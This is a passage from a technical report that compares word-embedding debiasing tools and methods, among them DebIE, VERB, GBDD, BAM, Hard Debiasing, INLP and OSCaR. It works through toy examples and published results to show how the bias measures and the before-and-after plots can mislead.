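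*A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019), which introduced both methods, mentions a similar problem with flowers and insects. Someone may want the vectors to treat insects as no less pleasant than flowers but still distinguish the two. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that no ready-made gender specification will remove every gender stereotype, and that their own specifications cover only male and female words.

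### What DebIE measures

For explicit specifications, DebIE computes WEAT, ECT and the Bias Analogy Test, which checks whether the vectors complete stereotyped analogies. It takes one word from each list, say "man" (t1), "woman" (t2), "programmer" (a1) and "homemaker" (a2), and computes two new vectors:

q1 = t1 − t2 + a2

q2 = a1 − t1 + t2

In a biased embedding, q1 ("man" minus "woman" plus "homemaker") should be closer to "programmer" than to family words other than "homemaker", and q2 should be closer to "homemaker" than to career words other than "programmer". The test tries every combination of words, and the score is how often the stereotyped answer is closer. Lauscher and colleagues got scores of only 36 to 46 per cent for gender, science and art in three embeddings that had not been debiased. They concluded that the biases do not show up strongly in analogies, despite the famous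 examples.

Two further tests measure implicit bias, meaning how easily a program can separate the two target lists. The first sorts the words into two clusters without using their list labels. The second trains a classifier on all the target words but one, uses it to predict which list the missing word belongs to, and repeats this for each word. With lists of equal length, guessing would score 50 per cent and perfect separation 100 per cent. These tests follow a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, who found that words remained easy to separate after debiasing.

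Debiasing can also distort how the vectors represent word meanings. DebIE checks for this with SimLex-999 and WordSim-353, two collections of word pairs that people have rated for similarity or relatedness. It ranks the pairs by human rating and by the cosine between their vectors, then correlates the two rankings. If the correlation falls after debiasing, the vectors have become worse at representing meaning.

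The bias measures often disagree. Lauscher and colleagues' word2vec vectors had no statistically significant gender bias according to WEAT, but they had an ECT of −0.24, which indicates strong bias. The GloVe vectors had a high WEAT score of 1.28, but their ECT of 0.84 suggests little bias.

### General Bias Direction Debiasing

General Bias Direction Debiasing (GBDD) is Linear Projection with a different way of finding the direction. The program pairs every word in the first target list with every word in the second and subtracts one vector from the other, so two lists of eight words give 64 differences. It stacks these in a matrix and computes the top singular vector b, which is the unit vector that makes

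Σ (d · b)²

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the differences d. Linear Projection then removes b from every word in the vocabulary.

Earlier methods used matched word pairs such as "father" and "mother". Lauscher and colleagues found this too restrictive and expected that using more differences between word vectors would give a more reliable bias direction.

However, the 64 differences come from only 16 word vectors, and pairing everything with everything has a side effect. If m and f are the averages of the two lists, then

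mean of (d · b)² = (b · (m − f))² + variance of list 1 along b + variance of list 2 along b

The first term pulls b towards the direction between the two averages, which the user wants to remove. The other two pull it towards any direction along which the words within a list differ. If a list of male words runs from "king" to "dude", b may partly capture formality, and GBDD will then remove some information about formality along with gender. Choosing similar words within each list reduces this risk.

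### The Bias Alignment Model

The Bias Alignment Model (BAM) adapts a technique for matching embeddings in two languages, which rotates one embedding until its words line up with their translations in the other. BAM treats the two target lists as translations of each other. It forms the same pairs as GBDD, puts the first words in the columns of a matrix X1 and the second words in X2, and computes a singular value decomposition:

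X2 X1ᵀ = U Σ Vᵀ

W = U Vᵀ

W is an orthogonal map, which means that it can rotate or mirror the space but keeps all lengths and angles. The mapped copy of the embedding is therefore exactly as biased as the original. Any reduction comes from averaging the two:

x' = ½ (x + Wx)

In the toy embedding, with "he" and "she" as the only pair, at least two maps take "he" to "she". One mirrors the space by flipping the sign of the first number. Averaging then sets that number to zero, as Linear Projection did. The other rotates the first two numbers by about 106 degrees, which moves "she" to a new place instead of back to "he".

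| Cosine | Original | BAM with mirror map | BAM with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | −0.28 | 1 | −0.28 |
| engineer, he | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| engineer, she | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| nurse, he | −0.14 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| nurse, she | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The mirror map removes the stereotype. The rotation only weakens each association by about a third, and "he" and "she" remain as far apart as before.

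When the program pairs every word in one list with every word in the other, X2 X1ᵀ is the product of the two lists' vector sums, however long the lists are. This determines where W sends the average of the first list, but many maps of the remaining directions satisfy the formula equally well, and which one is used depends on the numerical routine that computes the decomposition. This may help explain why BAM's results vary so much between embeddings.

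### Test results and the order of the methods

Lauscher and colleagues tested both methods, alone and combined, with science and art words as targets and male and female words as attributes. They used similar words, such as "biophysics" for "physics", to compute the changes and kept the original lists for scoring. The results for fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia were:

| Method | WEAT | ECT | Clustering accuracy | Classifier accuracy | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 |
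|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.735 | 100% | 100% | 0.382 | 0.738 |
| GBDD | 0.96 | 0.847 | 63% | 50% | 0.384 | 0.738 |
| BAM | 0.10 | 0.718 | 100% | 100% | 0.377 | 0.704 |
| BAM, then GBDD | 0.18 | 0.944 | 65% | 65% | 0.377 | 0.702 |
| GBDD, then BAM | 0.57 | 0.903 | 60% | 50% | 0.364 | 0.726 |

GBDD made science and art words hard to separate but left a statistically significant WEAT score. BAM left the words easy to separate, but its WEAT score was no longer significant. With GloVe, however, BAM lowered the score only from 1.28 to 1.08.

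The word-similarity scores barely changed after GBDD, even though the classifier could no longer distinguish science from art. That loss might well harm software that sorts articles by subject, so a steady SimLex score does not prove that debiasing was harmless. A classifier accuracy of 50 per cent also does not prove that the groups have merged. When Lauscher and colleagues tested German vectors they had not debiased, the classifier also scored 50 per cent, but clustering separated the words with 98 per cent accuracy.

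The German vectors also show why it helps to measure bias before correcting it. They had almost no gender bias on this test (a WEAT score of 0.05), but a BAM correction learned from English moved the score to −0.97, so science became the subject more closely associated with female terms.

DebIE lets users run the two methods in either order. The order can matter because the second method computes its direction or map from vectors that the first has already changed. In the toy embedding, running GBDD first makes "he" and "she" identical, which leaves BAM nothing to align, and "engineer" has a cosine of 0.42 with both. If BAM runs first and uses the rotation, GBDD removes a different direction. The pronouns still become identical, but their cosine with "engineer" is 0.27.

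In the fastText experiment, running BAM first gave the lower WEAT score, and running GBDD first made the words harder for the classifier to separate. With GloVe, running GBDD first was better on both measures. Since neither order is always best, users should try both.

DebIE's five steps use the same word lists to change the vectors and to score them. A user can keep seed words and evaluation words separate by downloading the debiased embedding, uploading it again and testing it with different lists.

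Removing more directions does not easily fix the bias that GBDD leaves behind. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tested a closely related method, which finds its directions from matched gender pairs, on GloVe, word2vec and fastText. Removing the first direction brought neutral words close to zero on the gender axis, as expected, because the method removes that component. Removing more directions made WEAT scores go up and down, and words increasingly lost their original neighbours.

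### The before-and-after plots

After debiasing, DebIE draws the words from the specification in two PCA plots, one for the original vectors and one for the changed vectors. In the plots Lauscher and colleagues published for the fastText experiment, the original vectors for science and art words form separate groups, with science nearer the male words and art nearer the female ones. After BAM, the male and female words mix, but science and art remain apart. After GBDD, the science and art words mix, at roughly equal distances from the male and female words. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that both the explicit and the implicit bias are gone.

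For GBDD, this conclusion contradicts their own WEAT score of 0.96, which they describe elsewhere as a failure to fully remove the explicit bias. The plot shows two of the 300 dimensions, while WEAT uses all of them, so a user who relied on the plot would have stopped debiasing too early.

Two PCA plots are also hard to compare if the program computes the axes separately for each. Friedrich and colleagues do not specify whether DebIE does this. In the toy embedding, the horizontal axis of the first plot mostly shows gender, and the vertical axis mostly shows the difference between pronouns and occupations. Once Linear Projection has removed gender, a new PCA puts that difference on the horizontal axis. The occupations then seem to have moved sideways away from the pronouns, although the gap between them has not changed. The new vertical axis holds less than 1 per cent of the variance, and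 if the plotting software stretches it to fill the frame, the small remaining difference between "engineer" and "nurse" will look large. PCA can also flip an axis arbitrarily, which makes groups swap sides.

Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, discuss the same problem for data that change over time. Separate projections can suit each moment better, but they may be unstable because each is computed without the others. A single projection of all the data should be more stable but show each moment less well. The simplest way to use a single projection for debiasing is to compute the axes from the original vectors and use them for both plots. Any movement on the screen then reflects a real change in the vectors, but the plot may not show changes in other directions.

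Another option is to line up the plots afterwards. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) argue that side-by-side plots become confusing when they contain thousands of points and distort the data differently. Their tool for comparing embeddings, *Emblaze*, rotates and scales the plots to match as closely as possible, then animates the points from one to the other. This removes flips and needless rotation, but it can't restore a dimension that one of the plots leaves out.

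DebIE shows even a well-aligned plot only after the user has chosen the word lists and the method and the program has changed the vectors, so the plot can't guide that change. It can show an obvious failure, such as two groups that are still far apart, and the user can then try other settings. But it doesn't show which word skewed the direction or which setting to try next. Rathore and colleagues make the related criticism that DebIE presents only the end result.

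### A code library and an earlier visual method

A few months before DebIE, which Friedrich and colleagues call the first integrated platform for measuring and reducing bias in word embeddings, a code library had already combined the two. Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar (2020) describe this Python library in *Fair Embedding Engine*. It has separate modules for loading an embedding, debiasing it, computing bias scores, drawing plots and writing reports. It offers three debiasing methods, including Hard Debiasing. A report on a single word combines its bias scores with a plot and a word cloud of its neighbours. The library handles only gender bias in English and requires users to write code, though code makes it easier to repeat an analysis on many embeddings. DebIE's web version requires no code and accepts any bias that the user can express in word lists. In 2020, another Python library, WEFE, could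 only measure bias. The version that Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025) present in *WEFE* has five debiasing methods and lets users define other kinds of bias besides gender bias.

Gyamfi, Rao and colleagues (2020) linked debiasing more closely to visualisation in *deb2viz*, an earlier method they presented at a 2019 conference. They divide the embedding into related low-dimensional subspaces, where they even out the distances from words that should be neutral to gendered words such as "he" and "she". They then adjust the distances between the neutral words and suitable neighbours to reduce the bias further. They report competitive results on several benchmarks with word2vec vectors.

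## VERB: a projected view tied to each change

VERB (Visualization of Embedding Representations for deBiasing) plots a small set of words before, during and after a debiasing run, so the user can follow the change in stages. A preprint described the tool in April 2021, and Rathore and colleagues published the journal version in March 2024. The team came from the University of Utah, the University of California, Los Angeles, and Visa's research arm, and included Dev and Phillips, who had devised Linear Projection.

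Rathore and colleagues drew up three aims for VERB after talking with machine-learning experts and getting feedback from two conference tutorials. First, the plots should show that a bias exists without distorting the straight directions that debiasing methods rely on. Second, the tool should break each debiasing method into steps, so that users can see what each step does and combine parts of different methods. Third, users should be able to export the changed vectors and load them into other software.

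VERB runs in a web browser and opens with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 100,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia and news text. The screen has a control panel for words and settings, a plot, and a text panel that explains the current step.

### Passive and active tools

In their 2021 preprint, Rathore and colleagues call VERB active and all earlier visual tools passive, meaning for inspection only. This was too sweeping, because the library that Kumar and colleagues released in October 2020 already let programmers plot some words, run Hard Debiasing and plot them again.

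DebIE, which Friedrich and colleagues published a month before the preprint, is the clearest counterexample because it both changes and plots the vectors. The preprint nevertheless describes DebIE as only calculating existing bias scores.

Rathore and colleagues are more careful in the journal version, where they call "many" earlier tools passive and acknowledge that DebIE also offers debiasing methods. They still claim that VERB shows the intermediate steps and DebIE doesn't, which is correct. A VERB user can look at the gender direction before the program changes any vectors and choose other seed words if it seems wrong.

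So the passive–active distinction separates WordBias from DebIE, but not DebIE from VERB. VERB also isn't ahead of DebIE in every respect, since DebIE offers five bias tests and two checks on word similarity, while VERB's interface computes only WEAT.

### Four ways to find a direction

VERB needs a concept direction before it can draw a gender axis or remove gender from the vectors. It offers four methods for computing one, each of which returns a single unit vector. The AllenNLP programming library adopted the same four methods, and its *bias_direction* documentation describes the input for each.

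**PCA** takes a single list that mixes both groups, such as "man, woman, brother, sister, he, she", and returns the direction along which these words spread out most. It doesn't use information about which group each word belongs to.

**Paired PCA** takes two word lists in matching order, so that "man" is paired with "woman" and "brother" with "sister". It subtracts one vector in each pair from the other and finds the direction that best fits the differences. DebIE's GBDD does the same with every possible pairing.

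**Two-means** is Dev and Phillips's method of subtracting one group average from the other. The two lists can have different lengths.

**Classifier normal** also takes two word lists of any length. Like the analogy explorer, it separates the lists with a linear support vector machine and uses the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Only the words closest to the boundary affect its position, so a word far from the other group may have no influence.

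The four methods can disagree sharply about the same seed words. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word, the first for gender and the second for royalty:

- man = (1, 0)
- woman = (−1, 0)
- king = (1, 4)
- queen = (−1, 2)

"King" is more strongly royal than "queen" here, as it might be if the training text mentioned thrones and crowns more often with kings than with queens. The ideal gender direction is (1, 0). The table shows how far each method's direction is from it, and how much of two gender gaps would remain after Linear Projection.

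| Method | Angle to the ideal direction | Gap between "man" and "woman" that remains | Gap between "king" and "queen" that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 75° | 97% | 50% |
| Paired PCA | 32° | 53% | 23% |
| Two-means | 27° | 45% | 32% |
| Classifier normal | 0° | 0% | 71% |

PCA mostly finds royalty, because these four words differ more in royalty than in gender. Two-means gets closer to gender, but its direction includes some royalty because the male average is more royal than the female one. Paired PCA includes slightly more royalty because it squares the differences, which gives more weight to the larger gap between "king" and "queen". The classifier finds only gender, because the two groups lie directly opposite each other across the boundary. It therefore leaves the difference in royalty between "king" and "queen" unchanged, which accounts for the 71 per cent.

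Whether those 71 per cent are a flaw depends on the purpose. The classifier's direction should suit someone who wants to remove only gender. But anyone who considers the weaker association of "queen" with royalty a stereotype would want to remove that difference too, and no single direction removes both differences.

The choice of direction method also matters with real vectors. When Rathore and colleagues applied Linear Projection with male and female names as seed words, the resulting WEAT score was 1.17 with the PCA direction and 0.95 with the classifier's. They complain that researchers often use whichever direction method came with their debiasing method.

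PCA is also useful for concepts that have no opposing groups. One of VERB's debiasing methods, for instance, needs a direction for occupations in general, and a user can enter "engineer", "lawyer", "nurse" and "maid" as one list. Two-means would need a second list for contrast. Rathore and colleagues found that PCA gave more intuitive results for this purpose.

### From one view to the next

To illustrate Linear Projection, Rathore and colleagues enter "man, he" and "woman, she" as seed words, choose two-means and add some occupations as evaluation words. VERB then goes through four stages:

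1. **Starting view.** PCA picks the two directions along which the entered words spread out most. The centre of the plot is always the zero point of the embedding, because cosines depend on angles measured from there.
2. **Rotation.** VERB turns the viewpoint until the gender direction lies along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the direction of greatest remaining spread. "Receptionist" and "nurse" now appear towards the female side, and "banker" and "engineer" towards the male side.
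3. **Change.** Linear Projection removes the gender component from every vector in the table, and the plotted words slide onto a vertical line.
4. **New view.** VERB runs PCA on the changed vectors and turns the viewpoint again, which spreads the words back over the plot.

Only the third stage changes any vectors. In *An Interactive Visual Demo of Bias Mitigation Techniques for Word Representations*, Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2022) include a caption for the rotation explaining that only the view has changed so far.

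The three-number toy embedding from the start of the report shows why the distinction matters. Its starting view is almost the same as the rotated one, because the first PCA axis is about 5 degrees from the gender direction. The table gives each word's on-screen position in the later stages, with the horizontal coordinate first.

| Word | After the rotation | After Linear Projection | In the new PCA view |
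|---|---|---|---|
| he | (0.80, −0.17) | (0, −0.17) | (−0.17, 0.58) |
| she | (−0.80, −0.17) | (0, −0.17) | (−0.17, 0.58) |
| engineer | (0.30, 0.72) | (0, 0.72) | (0.72, 0.63) |
| nurse | (−0.40, 0.75) | (0, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.53) |

Linear Projection sets the horizontal positions to zero and leaves the heights unchanged. Every word then moves again in the new PCA view. The word "engineer" moves from the vertical axis to the right-hand side, although its vector doesn't change in this step.

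VERB's main advantage as a display is that it separates these two kinds of movement, which before-and-after PCA plots can mix together.

Rathore and colleagues also tried showing several plots at once, one for each major step, but users had to work harder to track words between plots, so the final design uses a single plot with smooth animation. The animation makes a word easy to follow, but the dots move both when the viewpoint turns and when the data changes. The user has to read the text panel to tell which is happening.

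### The case for linear views

All of VERB's views are linear, so straight lines in the embedding stay straight on the screen. In the rotated view, the horizontal gap between "temperamental" and "rational" is their true difference along the gender direction, even though the plot leaves out other dimensions.

The change made by Linear Projection also takes place entirely within the picture. Let w be the vertical axis, which is at right angles to the concept direction v. After the change, a word's height is

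w · x' = w · x − (v · x)(w · v) = w · x

because w · v is 0. The word keeps its height and slides sideways by exactly v · x. The same calculation works for any other direction at right angles to v, so a 50-dimensional vector also keeps its components in the 48 dimensions that the plot leaves out.

t-SNE can't offer this, and neither can UMAP, a newer method that also arranges points mainly to preserve neighbourhoods. In such a plot, removing gender could send words off in several directions at once, and running the method again on the changed vectors could rearrange everything. Rathore and colleagues reject both methods. They also decided against the approach of InterAxis, an earlier tool in which users build the axes of a plot from attributes of the data, because the individual numbers in a word vector have no meaning of their own.

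These are good reasons to prefer a linear view for this task. But Rathore and colleagues also suggest that users needn't worry about distortion in the dimensions they can't see. That is true of a word's components under Linear Projection, but not of the relations between words, which depend on all the dimensions together.

The plot can look the same whether Linear Projection has barely changed the distance between two words or nearly merged them. For example, the words in each of two pairs might be at the same height on the screen and 0.3 apart horizontally, but 1.2 apart in the hidden dimensions in the first pair and only 0.1 apart in the second. Linear Projection makes the words in each pair coincide on the screen. In the full space, it reduces the distance between the first two words by 3 per cent, from 1.24 to 1.20, and the distance between the second two by 68 per cent, from 0.32 to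 0.10.

VERB does give users some access to the full vectors. Clicking on a word lists its nearest neighbours in all dimensions, before and after the change. Hovering over it shows its dot product with the concept direction. In the example above, the neighbour lists would probably show the difference between the two pairs, but only if the user thought to check them. At one of the tutorials, a participant asked for a discussion of what is lost in going from 50 dimensions to two. WordBias does not use such plots because of that loss.

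### The royalty example

An unexpected pattern can suggest what to examine next. Rathore and colleagues demonstrate this with a concept that few people would think of as a bias. They use "king, queen" and "man, woman" as the two groups of seed words, and two-means finds a direction from common to royal. They then add seven adjectives as evaluation words. In the rotated view, "obnoxious", "attentive", "plain" and "considerate" lie towards the common side, and "fancy", "important" and "majestic" lie towards the royal side.

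They then remove the royalty direction with Linear Projection. In the new PCA view, "man" and "king" are on the right, and "woman" and "queen" on the left. "Important" and "obnoxious" lie more towards the male words, and "considerate" and "attentive" more towards the female ones. The plot no longer separates the words by royalty and now shows a gender stereotype.

The four words from the direction example show how this happens. The royal average is (0, 3) and the common average is (0, 0), so the royalty direction is (0, 1). Gender cancels out because each group has one male and one female word. Linear Projection sets the second number of every word to zero:

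- man and king = (1, 0)
- woman and queen = (−1, 0)

The change removed the larger contrast, so gender is the only difference left, and PCA has to put it on the horizontal axis. Before the change, the first PCA axis was 75 degrees away from gender.

So Linear Projection succeeded in removing royalty, as instructed. The gender associations behind the pattern that Rathore and colleagues call residual were in the vectors from the start, and the example doesn't show that removing royalty strengthened them.

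A PCA axis only approximates the gender direction, so a user who notices the pattern should check it more directly. The user can enter "man, king" and "woman, queen" as new seed words and rotate the view to the direction they define. If the adjectives still lean the same way, the user can remove the gender direction as well.

To remove both concepts, the user has to export the changed table and load it as a new embedding. According to the instructions that Rathore and colleagues published with the code, this means editing a file path in the program and supplying vectors in GloVe's format. In the toy version, the second removal would put all four words at (0, 0), so software could no longer tell "king" from "woman".

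The royalty example is weak evidence of bias because it rests on seven adjectives that the researchers chose, without a score or a comparison with other adjectives. "Majestic" is also close to "king" and "queen" partly because of what it means. The example is more useful for showing that users can find new questions when they look again at the changed vectors.

VERB comes with more than a dozen prepared examples, some about age, ethnicity and nationality. In the nationality example, "good" and "right" lie towards "america" and "canada", and "wrong" and "evil" towards "iran" and "iraq". Rathore and colleagues report that Linear Projection removes this association. With only two countries in each group, the direction may reflect news coverage of war as much as nationality.

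### What the user controls

The user chooses the words that define the concept, one of the four methods for finding the direction, and one of four debiasing methods for changing the vectors. Hard Debiasing also needs a list of word pairs, such as "boy" and "girl", that should stay equally far apart. The user also chooses the evaluation words, which affect the PCA views. Buttons let the user move back and forth through the steps and hide labels or points. The user can compare WEAT scores before and after the change, edit the word lists used to calculate them, and export the whole changed table as a file.

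Users can't drag a word to a new position, and the plot doesn't affect the calculation, because VERB computes the concept direction from the full vectors. Rathore and colleagues credit the tool with "guiding the modification" of an embedding, which is fair if they mean that the plot helps people choose better settings.

The seed words offer the best example. Suppose a user enters "man, king" and "woman, queen" from the two-number embedding to define gender, and chooses two-means. The direction comes out as (0.89, 0.45), and in the rotated view the words have these horizontal positions:

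| Word | Position on the supposed gender axis |
|---|---|
| king | 2.68 |
| man | 0.89 |
| queen | 0 |
| woman | −0.89 |

"Queen" is exactly in the middle of the axis, although the user entered it as a female word, and "king" is three times as far from the middle as "man". Both are signs that the axis mixes gender with royalty. The user can drop "king" and "queen", see "man" and "woman" move to 1 and −1, and then run the debiasing.

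The picture is less helpful for deciding when to stop. The Linear Projection formula places every word on the vertical line, whether the seed words are good or bad. The new PCA view is more informative because it can still show groups of words that should not be there. Rathore and colleagues advise caution with the WEAT score and recommend a deeper numerical analysis outside the tool.

Finding a bias also depends on the user. Rathore and colleagues write that VERB can help people without prior intuitions find problems, but they also list as a limitation that it can't identify unknown biases automatically. The royalty example fits the limitation better. The gender pattern became visible because the seed words happened to include words for both men and women. If the two groups had been "king, prince" and "man, boy", the plot would have had no female words to reveal it.

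### Changes to words that are not on the screen

VERB can display up to 10,000 words, but the labels soon become cluttered, and Rathore and colleagues recommend a few dozen. The debiasing still applies to the whole table. When a user applies Linear Projection with 30 words on screen, it changes 100,000 vectors, so the plot shows 0.03 per cent of the words affected.

Most of the other words may change only slightly, because they have almost no component along the concept direction. But some words have a large component for good reasons. "Grandpa" should be male, and someone removing gender from occupations may not think to add it to the plot. Removing the royalty direction might cause "crown" to lose some of its connection to monarchs, which would make a history search engine less useful.

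A small sample can easily miss such side effects. If the change damaged 1,000 of the 100,000 words, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 74 per cent of the time. Users also tend to choose words for a VERB plot that show the stereotype most clearly, rather than a random sample.

The simplest way to guard against this is to add words to the evaluation list. Besides the occupations that should lose their gender association, a user can include words that should keep it, such as "grandpa" and "grandma", and words unrelated to gender. Comparing these words' neighbours before and after the change gives some warning of damage. To check the remaining words, the user has to export the table and run a program that compares every word's neighbours in the old and new vectors.

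## VERB: four ways of changing the vectors, step by step

The choice of debiasing method determines which of VERB's 100,000 vectors change and by how much. VERB offers four methods: Linear Projection, Hard Debiasing, Iterative Nullspace Projection and OSCaR. All four edit vectors that have already been trained. The alternative is to balance the training text and retrain the vectors. In their tutorial slides, *A Visual Tour of Bias Mitigation Techniques for Word Representations*, Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) call this alternative expensive and hard to extend to other biases, and add that it still leaves a large bias.

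### Linear Projection

Linear Projection removes each vector's component along the concept direction, so the words collapse onto a vertical line in VERB's rotated view. Words at similar heights on that line overlap, so VERB ends with a new PCA view that spreads them out along two other directions.

Linear Projection changes every word, including words that are gendered by definition. In *OSCaR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) measured the resulting harm with natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another. With ordinary GloVe vectors, their program gave a 97 per cent probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After debiasing by projection, the probability fell to 16 per cent, and the program's most likely answer was that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other.

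### Hard Debiasing

Hard Debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to avoid this loss by treating three kinds of words differently:

- **Neutral words**, such as "nurse", lose their component along the gender direction. The program then rescales each vector to length 1. This step is called neutralising.
- **Defining words**, such as "he" and "she", stay as they are.
- **Listed pairs**, such as "boy" and "girl", keep a gender difference, but the program makes it symmetrical. This step is called equalising.

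To equalise a pair, the program averages the two vectors to get μ and removes the gender component from the average to get ν. Each word e in the pair then becomes

e' = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (e_v − μ_v) / |e_v − μ_v|

where e_v and μ_v are the parts of e and μ that lie along the gender direction v. The two words now share everything except gender. The fraction points towards the male end for one word and the female end for the other, and the square root gives both vectors length 1.

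Subtracting μ_v matters because both words in a pair can lie on the same side of zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lay on the female side in their word2vec vectors, possibly because of phrases such as "male nurse". Suppose that in the three-number toy embedding, where positive first numbers are male, the two words are

- male = (−0.28, 0.96, 0)
- female = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

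Their average is (−0.44, 0.88, 0), so ν is (0, 0.88, 0). "Male" lies to the right of the average and "female" to the left, and the formula gives

- male = (0.47, 0.88, 0)
- female = (−0.47, 0.88, 0)

After neutralising, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.29 with both "male" and "female". If the program had skipped the subtraction and only rescaled the gender components, both words would have ended up at (−0.47, 0.88, 0), and software could not have told them apart.

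Equalising also changes the distance between the words, which grows from 0.36 to 0.95 in this example. Rathore and colleagues describe a different rule for VERB that leaves the distance between the words of a pair unchanged.

In VERB's example, the seed words are "he, man" and "she, woman", the listed pairs are "boy–girl" and "sister–brother", and the evaluation words are four occupations. After the rotation to the gender axis, the occupations and the listed pairs move onto the vertical line, while the four seed words stay where they are. The two words in each listed pair then move back out to opposite sides of the line. A final PCA view spreads out the result.

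The plot clearly shows which words the method protects, but these are only words that the user has entered. VERB treats the seed words as the defining words and neutralises every word that is neither a seed word nor in a listed pair. With the lists above, "grandpa" would lose its gender, as it does under Linear Projection.

A longer list helps, but someone has to decide what belongs on it. The list of gendered words that Dev and colleagues used for Hard Debiasing includes "uncle" and "niece", but also "beard", "lion" and "obstetrics". Equalising can also erase legitimate differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite "to grandfather a regulation", which means to exempt existing cases from a new rule. "Grandmother" has no such meaning, so making the two words identical apart from gender removes the distinction.

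Rathore and colleagues note that Hard Debiasing needs a two-sided concept, which rules out nationality. This limit comes from using one direction per concept, as VERB does. Along a single direction, the fraction in the formula can only be v or −v, so a word can go in only two places. If a user tried to equalise "american", "canadian" and "iranian", at least two of them would become identical, unless one lay exactly at the average, where the formula would divide by zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues defined the method for larger sets of words and for concepts with several directions, partly so that it could handle race and religion.

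### Iterative Nullspace Projection

After finding that debiased words remained easy to separate, Gonen and Goldberg helped to develop a method that keeps removing directions until a simple classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call it Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). With two groups of words, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups.
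2. Take the classifier normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and remove it from every vector with Linear Projection.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its normal too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than guessing, or after a set number of rounds.

Each new normal is at right angles to all the earlier ones. After n rounds, the result is therefore

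x' = x − (w1 · x) w1 − (w2 · x) w2 − … − (wn · x) wn

where w1 to wn are the normals, scaled to length 1. The "nullspace" in the name is the set of vectors for which a classifier's normal gives a dot product of zero, so that the classifier has nothing to go on.

VERB demonstrates two rounds with 12 male words, such as "he", "uncle" and "mr", and 11 female words, such as "she", "aunt" and "niece". The first classifier separates the groups perfectly. VERB turns the view until the normal is horizontal, with one group on each side, and the words then collapse onto the vertical line. It trains the second classifier on the changed vectors and turns the view to the new normal. The groups now partly overlap. After the second collapse and a final PCA view, VERB finds no classifier that is good enough and stops.

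The two-number embedding from the previous section shows how a second classifier can succeed. Its first number is gender and its second is royalty.

| Word | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| king | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

Round 1 removes the gender axis. But "king" still has a higher royalty value than "queen", so a classifier that labels a word male only if its royalty is above 3 gets three of the four words right. Round 2 removes royalty as well. A classifier can then no longer tell the male words from the female ones, but it can't tell "king" from "woman" either.

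Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain why this happens in real embeddings. With a support vector machine, mainly the words closest to the boundary determine the normal. Removing the normal closes the gap between the groups, so no flat boundary can separate them perfectly any more. But words further from the boundary had no effect on the normal, and a new boundary can still separate many of them.

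INLP usually removes more than it does in two rounds on 23 words. Ravfogel and colleagues selected three groups from 150,000 GloVe words, namely the 7,500 that leaned most strongly towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most strongly towards "she" and 7,500 neutral ones, and ran 35 rounds. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0 per cent.

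With two groups, each round removes one dimension. In VERB's default 50-dimensional embedding, 35 rounds would leave only 15 dimensions. Projection also never lengthens a vector. *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that vectors shrink with each round and eventually reach zero, as they did in the table above.

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that so many rounds are necessary because gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. To support this, they compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man". A linear classifier scored 54.4 per cent after INLP and 80.7 per cent after the hand-picked directions were removed.

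Haghighatkhah and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation. They repeated the experiment but removed just one direction, the difference between the average male-leaning vector and the average female-leaning one. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 per cent, which INLP needed 14 rounds to reach. Their method is the same as Linear Projection with VERB's two-means direction, except that it uses thousands of labelled words instead of a handful. So the number of rounds seems to depend largely on how INLP chooses its directions.

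The single projection also did less damage. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. INLP changed 43 of these 120 neighbours, and the single projection changed 8.

INLP raised the correlation with human ratings on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs rated for similarity, from 0.373 to 0.489, while the single projection raised it only to 0.385. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the single projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478, so most of INLP's gain probably came from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing more gender. For most users, a single projection based on long word lists looks like the better choice, although a few extreme words can distort the averages.

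Newer methods need fewer steps but can still remove information unintentionally. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) notes that removing one concept tends to damage others. For example, some professions are strongly associated with gender, so removing gender can make it harder for software to identify a person's profession.

### OSCaR: turning instead of deleting

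OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification) separates two concepts, such as gender and occupation, without deleting either. The user supplies words for each concept, and the program computes a direction from them. If the two directions aren't at right angles, OSCaR rotates the occupation direction until they are, so that a word's position along one gives no information about its position along the other. Other words rotate along with it by smaller amounts.

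All of this happens in the plane that contains the two directions. A 50-dimensional vector keeps its other 48 components, so one that lies mostly outside the plane hardly changes.

Let α be the angle between the directions. The occupation direction has to turn by 90° − α. For a word at angle φ from the gender direction, on the same side as the occupation direction, the turn is

(90° − α) · φ / α if φ is at most α

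(90° − α) · (180° − φ) / (180° − α) if φ is larger

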